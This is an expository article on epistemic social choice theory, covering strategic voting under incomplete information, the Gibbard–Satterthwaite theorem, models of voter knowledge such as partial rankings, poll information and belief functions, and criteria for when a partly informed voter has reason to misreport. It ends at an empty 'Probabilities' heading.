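# Epistemic social choice theory: what voters know and how it bears on the choice of voting rule

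## What standard voting theory assumes voters know

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn many people's preferences into one decision, as in a national election or a panel choosing whom to hire. Part of it deals with strategic voting, which means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences in order to get a better result. The classical theorems on strategic voting, which date from the 1970s, assume that a voter knows how everyone else will vote. Researchers in epistemic social choice theory drop that assumption. They model what each voter knows about the others and ask which voting rules still give some voter a reason to misstate their preferences.

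"Epistemic" means "concerning knowledge", and the name "epistemic social choice" also has an older use. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet treated voting as a way for a group to find the correct answer to a question that has one, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, uses the name for the research that follows Condorcet. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes a voting rule in this sense as a "truth-tracking device". Voters in this research are unsure about a fact, and a good rule pools their evidence.

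Research on what voters know about each other need not assume that an election has a correct answer. Each voter has preferences but may lack information about the other voters. van Eijck (2013) used the name in this sense in *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic*, when he proposed a logic "for posing new questions in epistemic social choice theory". This research overlaps with the literature on voting as a way to find correct answers. List notes that jurors who all want the right verdict can still have an incentive to vote against their own private judgment.

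### Ballots, profiles and rules

An election has a finite set of candidates and a finite set of voters, each of whom ranks the candidates from best to worst without ties. A profile lists one ranking for each voter. A voting rule is a function from profiles of submitted ballots to a winner, so the winner depends only on the ballots, not on chance or on what the voters really want. A ballot is sincere if it states the voter's true ranking and a misreport otherwise.

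Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins, and the rest of each ranking has no effect. Under the Borda rule, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, each ballot over *m* candidates gives *m* − 1 points to the candidate in first place, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero for the last, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Both are positional scoring rules, which assign a weight to each position on the ballot. The weights never increase from top to bottom, and the first is larger than the last. For three candidates, the weights are (1, 0, 0) under plurality and (2, 1, 0) under Borda.

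Condorcet favored comparing candidates in pairs. A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If a third of the voters rank *x*, *y*, *z*, another third *y*, *z*, *x*, and the remaining third *z*, *x*, *y*, then two thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*. A voting rule based on Condorcet's idea must therefore also specify what happens when there is no Condorcet winner.

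A voting rule is resolute if it always selects exactly one winner. Plurality and Borda can both produce ties, so theorists usually make them resolute by fixing an order of the candidates in advance and choosing the tied candidate who comes first in that order.

### A three-voter election

Suppose three voters choose among candidates *a*, *b* and *c* by plurality, with ties broken in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. Their true rankings are these:

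| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

If all three vote sincerely, each candidate gets one first place, and the tie-breaking order makes *a* the winner, which is the worst result for voter 3. If she puts *b* on top instead, *b* wins with two first places. Her misreport is a manipulation because it gives her a winner she prefers while the other ballots stay fixed. Neither of the other voters can manipulate, because voter 2 already has her favourite and voter 1 can only change the winner to *c*, whom she ranks last.

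Voter 3's misreport may not harm the group. Candidate *b* is the Condorcet winner at this profile, since voters 1 and 3 prefer *b* to *a* and voters 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*. Sincere Borda voting would also have elected *b*, with 4 points against 3 for *a* and 2 for *c*. Sincere plurality voting does not elect *b* because it ignores second places, but voter 3's misreport gets *b* elected.

The example depends on the tie-breaking order. Without it, voter 3 would have to compare a three-way tie with an outright win for *b*, and her ranking of single candidates does not settle that comparison. This problem never arises with a resolute rule, which always elects a single candidate. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) describes two simple ways to make the comparison. An optimist judges a set of tied winners by its best member, so an optimistic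 voter 3 would prefer the tie, which includes *c*. A pessimist judges the set by its worst member and would prefer a certain win for *b*. *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) adopts a more cautious criterion, due to Jerry Kelly, under which one set is at least as good as a different set only if each of its members is at least as good as each member of the other. Under this criterion, voter 3 cannot compare the two outcomes.

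### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that even a cleverer rule than plurality will sometimes leave a voter in voter 3's position. Their theorem concerns strategy-proof rules, under which no voter has a manipulation at any profile. It is usually stated as follows.

**Theorem.** Let *F* be a resolute voting rule for three or more candidates, defined for every possible profile. Suppose that every candidate wins at some profile and that *F* has no dictator (a voter whose top-ranked candidate wins at every profile). Then *F* is not strategy-proof, meaning that at some profile *P*, some voter *i* whose true ranking is the one in *P* can get a winner she prefers to *F*(*P*) by submitting a different ballot *q* while the others vote as in *P*.

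Holliday and Pacuit's version replaces the condition that every candidate can win with unanimity, a stronger condition under which a candidate never wins if all voters rank the same other candidate above her. Their version follows from the one above because a unanimous rule must elect a candidate whom every voter ranks first, so every candidate can win.

Each of these conditions is needed, because dropping any one of them allows a strategy-proof rule. With two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority voting is strategy-proof. A dictatorship is also strategy-proof, as is a rule that holds a majority vote between *a* and *b* and ignores opinions of *c*, though *c* can then never win. Chance must be excluded too, because if the organisers draw one voter at random and elect that voter's favourite, nobody gains by misstating her first choice, a point that Holliday and Pacuit credit to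 Gibbard.

The theorem's conclusion is weaker than the slogan "every reasonable rule can be manipulated" suggests. Three voters and three candidates make 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and a rule counts as manipulable if a voter can manipulate it in just one of them. The theorem does not establish how often such profiles occur. The definition of a manipulation also refers to ballots and outcomes, not to the voter's state of mind, so "voter 3 can manipulate" can be true even if voter 3 doesn't know it.

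The proof in Gibbard (1973), *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, nevertheless implicitly concerns what voters know. Gibbard worked with game forms, schemes in which each person picks an action and the actions together determine an outcome. An action is dominant for a person if it serves her at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. A voter with a dominant action does not need to know how anyone else is voting. Gibbard proved that only trivial game forms guarantee every player a dominant action whatever her preferences. Under any other game form, the best action for some preferences depends on what others do.

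Blin and Satterthwaite (1977), in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, showed that under any voting procedure without a dictator, at least one voter's choice of ballot can depend on what she believes about others' preferences as well as on her own preferences. They also pointed out that this allows a second kind of manipulation, in which one voter changes another's ballot by misleading her.

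### What voter 3 would have to know

The three-voter election shows how much a voter's decision depends on her information. Suppose voter 3 knows the rule and her own ranking *c*, *b*, *a*, and is deciding whether to put *b* on top. Her best choice depends only on the first places on the other two ballots.

| First places on the other two ballots | Winner if she votes *c* | Winner if she votes *b* | Effect of voting *b*, for her |
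|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *a* | *a* | *a* | none |
| *a* and *b* | *a* | *b* | better |
| *a* and *c* | *c* | *a* | worse |
| *b* and *b* | *b* | *b* | none |
| *b* and *c* | *c* | *b* | worse |
| *c* and *c* | *c* | *c* | none |

The misreport helps her in one of the six rows. In two others it makes her favourite lose, and in one of those, where the other ballots name *a* and *c*, the candidate she likes least wins. A vote for *a*, her last choice, can never help her. If she knows that the other ballots are those of the example, she is in the second row and should vote *b*. If she knows nothing about them, she has no safe reason to vote insincerely, so the manipulation is of no use to her.

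Berzi and colleagues call the assumption of full knowledge "definitely unrealistic in many contexts", and conclude that a rule's failure to be strategy-proof may not always be a significant issue. The assumption does fit some settings. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of a hiring committee whose members announce their rankings one after another, so the last to speak has heard all the others. They also identify a further assumption, that the voter knows the voting rule. Voter 3 needs that knowledge too, because if the tie-breaking order had been *c*, *b*, *a*, her sincere ballot would have elected *c*, and a vote for *b* would have prevented that.

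A voter may still decide to misreport with much less than full information, as Hannu Nurmi observed in a 1987 study of several classic rules that Berzi and colleagues discuss. Suppose voter 3 in the table has learned only that nobody else puts *c* first. That leaves the rows *a* and *a*, *a* and *b*, and *b* and *b*. A vote for *b* never hurts her in these rows and helps her in one, so she can misreport without risk and without knowing either of the other ballots. Whether a rule is vulnerable in practice therefore depends on how much a voter needs to know and how easily she can find it out.

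Doubts about the assumption are nearly as old as the theorem. Sengupta (1978), *On a Difficulty in the Analysis of Strategic Voting*, argued that the notions of equilibrium then in use were inadequate for analysing strategic voting, and suggested a different framework. Sengupta (1980), a short note in the same journal, *Econometrica*, named the assumption in its title, *The Knowledge Assumption in the Theory of Strategic Voting*.

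Logicians took up the problem in the 2000s. In *Strategic voting and the logic of knowledge*, van Ditmarsch, Lang and Saffidine (2013) credit a 2004 paper by Samir Chopra, Eric Pacuit and Rohit Parikh with the first link they know of between voting and epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge. Pacuit (2006), presenting the work at a *Computational Social Choice Seminar*, claimed that a voter must have information about the others' preferences before she can decide to vote strategically. Computer scientists have since examined particular rules with voters' knowledge in mind. For example, in *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*, Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues studied how limited information affects the manipulability of plurality, Borda and four other rules.

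### Knowledge as truth in every open situation

All this work needs a definition of knowledge precise enough to calculate with. The standard definition in logic uses the set of situations that a voter cannot rule out, given what she has seen and heard. She knows a statement if it is true in all of them. If it is true in some and false in others, she does not know whether it is true.

Suppose now that voter 3 has heard that voter 2 will vote *a* but cannot tell whether voter 1 will vote *b* or *c*. She considers two situations possible, and she knows that voter 2 votes *a* because this is true in both. Voter 1 actually votes *b*, which gives voter 3 a manipulation. If voter 1 voted *c*, voter 3's sincere ballot would elect *c*, her favourite, and a vote for *b* would elect *a*. So she can manipulate, but she does not know that she can.

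Knowledge in this sense is never false. Correct information never rules out the actual situation, so a statement that is true in every situation the voter cannot rule out is also true in the actual one. Belief, however, can be false. A voter who is certain that voter 1 will vote *b*, when voter 1 will in fact vote *c*, has a false belief and no knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues consider only knowledge and truthful announcements to keep their first framework simple, though they note that the same tools can handle error and lies. Their model therefore excludes the deceived voter whom Blin and Satterthwaite had in mind.

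The definition also idealises the voter's powers of reasoning. Anything that follows from what she knows is true in every situation she considers possible, so she knows that too. If she knows the rule and every ballot, she automatically knows the winner, however laborious the count. A situation can include what voters know as well as how they rank the candidates. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, two situations have the same rankings, but voter 2 knows in only one of them that voter 1 prefers *a* to *d*.

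## Ways to describe what a voter knows about the other ballots

A voter's information set contains every combination of the other ballots that she cannot rule out. Researchers describe these sets in several formats. The shortest formats cannot express some ordinary kinds of knowledge, while descriptions in the most expressive format can be too long to write down.

The earlier three-voter election, in which voter 3 ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, shows the differences. Switching her top choice to *b* helps her only if one of the other ballots has *a* on top and the other has *b*, and hurts her only if exactly one of them has *c* on top. Voters 1 and 2 each have six possible rankings, so if she knows nothing about their ballots, she faces 36 possible pairs.

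### Partial rankings

A partial ranking specifies some comparisons between candidates and leaves the others open. Its completions are the full rankings that agree with it. If voter 3 knows only that voter 1 prefers *a* to *c*, the completions are *abc*, *acb* and *bac* (*abc* means *a* first, then *b*, then *c*). In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) study a voter who knows one partial ranking for each of the other voters. The voter's information set then consists of every profile that completes all these partial rankings.

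Suppose voter 3 knows that both of the others prefer *a* to *c*. Each of them then has three possible rankings, which makes nine possible pairs of ballots. Neither voter ranks *c* first in any of these pairs, so the switch to *b* never hurts voter 3, and it helps her in four of the nine. She therefore has a dominating manipulation (a misreport that is never worse than the sincere ballot and sometimes better), although she knows only one comparison for each of the other voters.

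Partial rankings cannot express the statement "voter 1 does not put *c* first". Four rankings of the three candidates fit this statement, namely *abc*, *acb*, *bac* and *bca*. No comparison between two candidates holds in all four, so the only partial ranking that allows them all is the empty one, which also allows *cab* and *cba*. A format that gives each voter a separate set of possible rankings can express the statement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues attribute this format to Hazon and coauthors.

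### Sets of profiles

Separate sets of possible ballots for each voter still cannot express a link between two voters' ballots. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that voters 1 and 2 have the same ranking, either *abc* or *bac*, but not which. The information set contains two pairs of ballots, (*abc*, *abc*) and (*bac*, *bac*). Any description that treats the two voters separately must also allow the mixed pairs (*abc*, *bac*) and (*bac*, *abc*).

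If the other two voters agree on *a* or on *b*, their candidate wins whatever voter 3 does, so she has no reason to misreport. If the mixed pairs are also possible, putting *b* on top becomes a dominating manipulation. A theorist who described her knowledge with two partial rankings would wrongly conclude that she should misreport.

Conitzer and colleagues avoid the problem in their general definition, which allows an information set to be any set of profiles of the other voters, provided the voter knows that it contains the true profile. They describe a level of information by the family of all information sets a voter might have. With no information, the family has one member, the set of all profiles. With complete information, each member contains a single profile.

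The three formats differ greatly in how many information sets they can describe, even with only two other voters and three candidates:

| Format | Information sets it can describe | "Voter 1 does not put *c* first" | "Voters 1 and 2 agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partial ranking per voter | 361 | no | no |
| One set of rankings per voter | 3,969 | yes | no |
| Any set of profiles | about 69 billion | yes | yes |

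Descriptions in the last format can be very long. Ten voters ranking five candidates can produce 120¹⁰ profiles, or about 6 × 10²⁰, and an information set may contain most of them. Partial rankings for the same ten voters need at most 100 comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues therefore require compact descriptions when they ask how hard it is to compute a manipulation. Computer scientists measure difficulty relative to the length of the input, so checking every profile on an exponentially long list would count as easy if the list itself were the input.

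Even a set of profiles leaves out what the other voters know, which takes the richer models called knowledge profiles.

### Poll information functions

Polls provide another compact format. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, define a poll information function as a function π that takes the ballots voters state in a poll and returns a report. If *b* is the full list of stated ballots, voter *i* knows her own ballot *bᵢ*, the report π(*b*) and how π works. Her information set is

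{ *c*₋ᵢ : π(*bᵢ*, *c*₋ᵢ) = π(*b*) },

where *c*₋ᵢ stands for a list of ballots for everyone except her. In words, she keeps every list that would have produced the same report when combined with her own ballot.

Some reports consist of the winner or the scores. Others use the majority graph, which has an arrow from *x* to *y* if a majority prefers *x* to *y*. The weighted majority graph adds the margin of each majority. If all three voters in the example answer a poll sincerely, voter 3 can work out the following:

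| The poll publishes | Report in the example | Pairs of ballots left for voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 36 |
| the plurality winner | *a* | 12 |
| the plurality scores | one first place each | 8 |
| the majority graph | *b* beats *a* and *c*; *a* beats *c* | 3 |
| the weighted majority graph | the same, each by one vote | 2 |
| every voter's ballot | the full profile | 1 |

Putting *b* on top is a dominating manipulation for her in every row except the first.

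In this model everyone answers the poll, but real pollsters question only a sample. Reijngoud and Endriss suggest simulating a sample by dropping some voters' answers before computing the report. Other researchers have since adopted the format. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) applies it to a social planner who wants to steer the outcome with partial information about voters' preferences.

Poll reports are less general than arbitrary information sets. Each profile produces exactly one report, so the information sets that a poll can give a voter with a particular ballot never overlap. Information sets from other sources can. For example, voter 3 might overhear that voter 1 prefers *a* to *c*, or that voter 1 prefers *b* to *c*. Both remarks are true if voter 1's ranking is *abc*, so the ballots don't determine which one she hears, and no single function of the ballots can represent what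 she might learn.

### Two ways of knowing the winner

Suppose voter 3 learns that *a* is winning. In the poll model, this means that *a* wins when her sincere ballot is included. Neither of the other two ballots can have *c* on top, because *c* would then win. Their top candidates must be *a* and *a*, or *a* and *b*, so the switch to *b* is safe.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider a voter who knows the current winner, but they determine that winner from the other ballots alone. Then *a* also wins if one of the other two ballots has *a* on top and the other has *c*, since the tie-breaking order favours *a*. Now 20 pairs of ballots are possible instead of 12, and in eight of them the switch would make *a* win instead of *c*, so she no longer has a dominating manipulation.

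Papers on "winner information" can therefore appear to disagree when they are only defining the term differently. Conitzer and colleagues report that most rules, including plurality, are immune to misreporting if a voter knows who wins on the others' ballots alone. Reijngoud and Endriss prove that plurality is open to misreporting if she knows who wins when her own ballot is counted too. Berzi and colleagues use the second definition but credit it to the 2011 paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which gives the first.

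The distinction disappears for reports that add up the ballots, such as plurality scores, Borda scores and the weighted majority graph. The voter can subtract her own contribution to get the totals for the other voters' ballots.

### Information that depends on the voter's own ranking

What a voter learns from the name of the winner depends on her own ballot. With her actual ranking, voter 3 can infer from *a*'s win that the top choices on the other two ballots are *a* and *a*, or *a* and *b*. If her true ranking were *b*, *c*, *a*, she would sincerely put *b* on top, and she would infer *a* and *a*, or *a* and *c*. A single family of information sets, the same for every ranking she might have, cannot represent this difference.

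In *Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information*, Gori (2021) proposed a framework that covers both earlier models. For each ranking *q* that voter *i* might have, an information function gives a family Ωᵢ(*q*) of nonempty sets of profiles of the other voters. If her true ranking is *q*, she can identify a set in Ωᵢ(*q*) that contains the true profile. The 2011 model is the special case in which the family is the same for every *q*. In a poll model, each set in the family consists of the profiles that produce the same report when combined with *q*. Gori's sets may overlap, and each voter can have her own information function, so one voter can be better informed than another.

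Gori (2019), in a draft with the same title, works through a voter with ranking *abc* who knows only pairwise counts for the four other voters. She knows that two of them prefer *a* to *b*, one prefers *a* to *c*, and two prefer *b* to *c*. Leaving aside which voter has which ranking, three lists fit these counts:

- *acb*, *bca*, *bca*, *cab*
- *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, *cba*
- *bac*, *bca*, *cab*, *cab*

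The counts thus reduce 1,296 possible profiles to 48. Gori also considers voters who know only a range for each count, such as "three or four". These ranges can overlap, since a count of three also fits "two or three", which is why it is useful to allow overlapping information sets.

### The comparison lemma

Reducing what voters know cannot make an immune rule manipulable. Formally, one level of information is at least as fine as another if, for every voter and every ranking she might have, each information set at the second level is a union of information sets at the first.

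**Lemma.** If some voter has a dominating manipulation under coarse information, then some voter has one under any finer information.

*Proof.* Suppose a voter has a dominating manipulation *q*′ at a coarse information set *E*. Choose a profile *P* in *E* at which *q*′ gives her a better winner than her sincere ballot. Since *E* is a union of finer sets, one of them, *D*, contains *P* and lies entirely inside *E*. The misreport *q*′ is never worse than the sincere ballot in *D*, because it is never worse anywhere in *E*, and it is better at *P*. So *q*′ is a dominating manipulation at *D*. ∎

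The proof for polls is in Reijngoud (2011), *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, the master's thesis behind the 2012 paper of the same name. Berzi and colleagues prove the general version and extend it to rules that allow ties. The lemma implies that a rule immune at one level of information is also immune at every coarser level. Complete information is at least as fine as any other level, so a strategy-proof rule is immune at every level.

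Under the lemma, a particular voter can still lose an opportunity to manipulate by learning more. Suppose voter 3 knows that *a* wins with her sincere ballot included, and both other ballots in fact have *a* on top. The switch to *b* looks worthwhile because, of the other two ballots, one might have *a* on top and the other *b*. If she then learns the scores, she sees that she cannot change the result and no longer has a reason to misreport. Endriss and colleagues point out that extra information can remove a manipulation at one profile but never makes a manipulable rule immune.

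The lemma also cannot compare every pair of polls. Under Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by the number of pairwise majority contests they win minus the number they lose, Reijngoud ranks all the poll types in a single chain. The majority graph determines the Copeland scores, and the scores determine the winner. This ranking fails under plurality, where neither the majority graph nor the winner determines the other. In the example, a voter who knows only the majority graph cannot rule out that both other ballots have *b* on top, but learning the winner would rule it out. A voter who knows only the winner cannot rule out that both have *a* on top, but learning the graph would. The two notions of knowing the winner are not comparable either.

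### Degrees of uncertainty about plurality scores

All these formats only sort profiles into possible and impossible ones. A voter may also know that one possibility is more likely than another without knowing by how much. Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, represent such knowledge in plurality elections with a set of probability distributions over the possible score lists. They use only the scores because nothing else affects who wins under plurality.

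The earlier formats are special cases of this one. A set of possible score lists corresponds to all the distributions that give that set probability 1, and a precise forecast corresponds to a single distribution. Under plurality, a partial ranking matters only through the candidates it allows in first place, so it also translates into a set of possible score lists.

Arbitrary sets of distributions are hard to compute with, so most of the paper uses belief functions. A belief function divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities. The probability of an event lies between the total weight of the sets where it occurs in every possibility and the total weight of the sets where it occurs in at least one.

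Suppose voter 3 is considering a switch to *b* and knows that voter 1 will put *b* on top. Voter 2 has ruled out *c* and is hesitating between *a* and *b*, with *a* more likely. Surugue and Destercke represent an opinion like voter 2's by putting weight 0.5 on {*a*} and 0.5 on {*a*, *b*}. The probability that voter 2 chooses *a* is then between 0.5 and 1. The switch helps voter 3 if voter 2 chooses *a* and changes nothing if voter 2 chooses *b*. An ordinary information set would record only that both choices are possible, and a single probability distribution would require an exact figure that nobody has.

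The same method can express declining trust in a poll. An earlier model by Reshef Meir treats only the score lists within a fixed distance of the published one as possible. Surugue and Destercke instead use several nested sets. For a poll of 30 voters that gives three candidates 10, 9 and 11 votes, they put weight 0.5 on a small set around the published result, 0.3 on a larger set, and 0.2 on the largest. The true scores then lie in the smallest set with probability at least 0.5 and in the middle one with probability at least 0.8.

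Belief functions cannot express every comparison of likelihoods, so the model needs the full sets of distributions for some of them. A belief function can also require very many weights. With thirty voters and three candidates, there are 496 possible score lists, and any of the 2⁴⁹⁶ − 1 nonempty sets of these lists could have a weight. Surugue and Destercke leave it to later work to find versions with a manageable number of parameters and to extend the model to rules other than plurality.

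## When a partly informed voter has reason to misreport

The same misreport may help a voter in one of the situations in her information set and harm her in another, so the set alone does not determine how she should vote. Researchers use several tests to decide whether such a voter has a reason to misreport, and the tests can give different results even in an election with three voters.

All the tests compare the winners that different ballots would produce. Let *E* be a voter's information set, the set of ballot combinations that the other voters might submit given what she knows, and let *s* be her sincere ballot. Write *w*(*q*, *P*) for the winner if she submits ballot *q* and the others submit combination *P*.

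### Tests that need only a ranking

Four definitions use nothing beyond the voter's ranking of the candidates:

- A misreport *q* is a *dominating manipulation* if *w*(*q*, *P*) is at least as good for her as *w*(*s*, *P*) at every *P* in *E*, and better at some *P* in *E*.
- She has *de re knowledge of manipulation* if there is one misreport *q* such that *w*(*q*, *P*) is better for her than *w*(*s*, *P*) at every *P* in *E*.
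- She has *de dicto knowledge of manipulation* if at every *P* in *E* there is some misreport *q* such that *w*(*q*, *P*) is better for her than *w*(*s*, *P*). Different profiles may require different misreports.
- A misreport *q* is a *pessimistic manipulation* if the worst winner it can produce across *E* is better for her than the worst winner that *s* can produce.

The Latin terms come from philosophy. A detective who knows that one of the guests is the thief has de dicto knowledge of a thief. She has de re knowledge only if she knows which guest it is. In *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?*, Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine (2018) study how all four definitions are related.

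The dominance test goes by several names. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues called a manipulation that passes it "weakly successful". Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, calls such a manipulation "safe" and applies the test to a voter who has seen some of the other ballots and knows nothing about the rest. Other authors use "safe manipulation" for a different problem, in which a voter invites like-minded voters to join her misreport without knowing how many will follow. Yoshimura also discusses "regret-free truth-telling", a dominance test for a voter who has observed the outcome. Despite its name, this test does not involve calculating regret.

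### Three states of knowledge in the three-voter election

In the earlier plurality election, voter 3 ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, and the tie-breaking order is *a*, *b*, *c*. The table shows the effect of her vote in three states of knowledge.

| What voter 3 knows | Votes of 1 and 2 | Winner if she votes *c* | Winner if she votes *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 2 votes *a*; voter 1 votes *a* or *b* | *a*, *a* | *a* | *a* |
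| | *b*, *a* | *a* | *b* |
| Voter 2 votes *a*; voter 1 votes *b* or *c* | *b*, *a* | *a* | *b* |
| | *c*, *a* | *c* | *a* |
| Voter 1 votes *b*; voter 2 votes *a* or *c* | *b*, *a* | *a* | *b* |
| | *b*, *c* | *c* | *b* |

Suppose voter 1 may vote *a* or *b*. Voting *b* is then a dominating manipulation for voter 3, because it never hurts her and it helps her if voter 1 votes *b*. But if voter 1 votes *a*, candidate *a* has two votes and wins whatever voter 3 does, so she has no manipulation in that profile. She therefore does not know, de re or de dicto, that she has a manipulation. Switching to *b* also would not improve her worst possible outcome, because her least preferred candidate may win whichever ballot she submits, so she has no pessimistic manipulation.

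If voter 1 might vote either *b* or *c*, no ballot dominates the sincere one, because voting *b* can lead to a worse outcome than voting sincerely, and voting *a* always elects *a*. Every ballot has the same worst outcome, *a*, so comparing worst cases gives no reason to misreport either.

Now suppose voter 3 knows that voter 1 votes *b* but cannot tell whether voter 2 votes *a* or *c*. Voting *b* guarantees that *b* wins, while the worst outcome of voting sincerely is *a*, so voting *b* is a pessimistic manipulation. It does not dominate the sincere vote, because *c* would win if she voted sincerely and voter 2 voted *c*.

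Neither the dominance criterion nor the worst-case criterion implies the other, but the literature sometimes confuses them. For example, Bakhtiari and colleagues adopt the worst-case criterion and say that Conitzer and colleagues did too, although the latter's 2011 paper defines dominance.

Voter 3 would have de re knowledge if she knew that one of the others votes *a* and the other votes *b*, but not who casts which vote. Voting *b* would then help her in both possible profiles. In the original example, a poll that publishes the plurality scores gives her this knowledge.

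### A voter who knows that she can manipulate but not how

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate de dicto knowledge with a Borda election for four candidates, in which ties go to *b*, then *c*, then *d*, then *a*. Voter 1 considers two profiles possible, *P* and *P*′, which the other two voters can tell apart. These rankings produce the scores in their example:

| Voter | Ranking in *P* | Ranking in *P*′ |
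|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c b a d* | *c b a d* |
| 2 | *b d a c* | *b d a c* |
| 3 | *d c a b* | *a c d b* |

If everyone votes sincerely, three candidates tie with 5 points in each profile, and *b* wins both times. Voter 1 can improve on *b* only by electing *c*. She must keep *c* on top to do so, because the other two ballots give *c* only 2 points. In second place *c* would reach 4 points, and any candidate she put first instead would have at least 5. That leaves six ballots to check, with scores listed in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*:

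| Voter 1's ballot | Scores in *P* | Winner in *P* | Scores in *P*′ | Winner in *P*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c b a d* (sincere) | 3, 5, 5, 5 | *b* | 5, 5, 5, 3 | *b* |
| *c a b d* | 4, 4, 5, 5 | *c* | 6, 4, 5, 3 | *a* |
| *c d b a* | 2, 4, 5, 7 | *d* | 4, 4, 5, 5 | *c* |
| *c d a b* | 3, 3, 5, 7 | *d* | 5, 3, 5, 5 | *c* |
| *c a d b* | 4, 3, 5, 6 | *d* | 6, 3, 5, 4 | *a* |
| *c b d a* | 2, 5, 5, 6 | *d* | 4, 5, 5, 4 | *b* |

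To elect *c*, she has to move *b* down, which means moving *a* or *d* up. Her only manipulation in *P* is the ballot *c a b d*, which raises *a*, but in *P*′ that ballot elects *a*, which is worse for her than *b*. The two ballots that work in *P*′ both raise *d*, and in *P* they elect *d*, her last choice. She therefore knows that she has a manipulation, but she doesn't know of any particular ballot that it is one. She also has no dominating or pessimistic manipulation, because sincere voting guarantees *b* and every ballot that could elect *c* might elect something worse than *b*.

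De dicto knowledge seems to have some practical interest, although van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude that it has none because the voter cannot act on it. Voter 1 cannot safely use it to choose her ballot, but she can be certain of gaining if she first finds out which profile is true. This gives her a clear reason to ask around before the election.

### How the tests are related

All four definitions amount to ordinary manipulation when the voter has complete information, but they differ when the voter has less. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove most of the following relations, each in a line or two.

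*De re knowledge implies a dominating manipulation.* If *q* is better than the sincere ballot at every profile in *E*, then it is never worse, and it is better at some profile because *E* contains the true one.

A voter who has a dominating manipulation knows that she has it. By definition, whether she has one depends only on her information set, which is the same in every situation she cannot distinguish from the actual one.

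*A dominating manipulation need not help in the actual profile.* The definition requires an improvement in at least one profile in *E*, which may not be the true one. If voter 1 might vote *a* or *b* and in fact votes *a*, voter 3's dominating manipulation changes nothing. The example also shows that a voter can know she has a dominating manipulation without knowing, even de dicto, that she has a manipulation.

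De re knowledge also implies de dicto knowledge, since the same misreport works in every profile the voter considers possible. The Borda election shows that de dicto knowledge implies neither de re knowledge nor a dominating manipulation. Finally, de re knowledge implies a pessimistic manipulation. In a profile where the misreport *q* produces its worst winner, the sincere ballot produces an even worse one, so sincere voting has a worse worst case than *q*.

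Bakhtiari and colleagues also show that a voter who knows only her own ranking can never know, even de dicto, that she has a manipulation under plurality. For all she knows, everyone else shares her ranking, in which case her favourite wins and she cannot gain by misreporting. The same argument works for any rule that elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first.

All these results depend on what the profiles in *E* describe. Conitzer and colleagues treat them as the other voters' ballots. Bakhtiari and colleagues treat them as the others' true preferences, and their dominance test assumes that the others vote sincerely. Holliday and Pacuit point out that a voter who knows the others' preferences may still be unsure how they will vote, because they may be voting strategically too. If she thinks they might submit any ballots, then for this test she is in the same position as a voter with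 no information.

### Regret

The ranking-based tests ignore how much a voter gains or loses. Minimax regret takes this into account. It requires a utility *u*(*x*) for each candidate *x*, a number that measures how much the voter values a win for *x*. Her regret for ballot *q* at profile *P* is the difference between the best result she could have obtained there and the result she gets:

max over all ballots *r* of *u*(*w*(*r*, *P*)) − *u*(*w*(*q*, *P*)).

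A voter who follows this test finds the largest regret each ballot could cause her within *E* and picks the ballot whose largest regret is smallest.

Let voter 3 value *c* at 2, *b* at 1 and *a* at 0, and suppose again that voter 2 votes *a* and voter 1 votes *b* or *c*. If voter 3 votes sincerely and voter 1 votes *b*, she gets 0 where she could have had 1, a regret of 1. If she votes *b* and voter 1 votes *c*, she gets 0 where she could have had 2, a regret of 2. Each ballot is the best choice in the other profile, so these are the maximum regrets, and she should vote sincerely. The same holds for any values that rank *c* above *b* and *b* above *a*, because the difference between *c* and *a*, which she risks by misreporting, is always larger than the difference between *b* and *a*, which she risks by voting sincerely.

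Her exact values do matter if voter 1 votes *b* and voter 2 may vote *a* or *c*. The sincere vote still risks the difference between *b* and *a*, but the misreport now risks only the difference between *c* and *b*. If she values *c*, *b* and *a* at 2, 1 and 0, the two ballots have the same maximum regret. If she values *b* at 1.5 instead, the misreport has a maximum regret of 0.5 and the sincere vote 1.5, so she should misreport even though neither ballot dominates the other.

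### Probabilities

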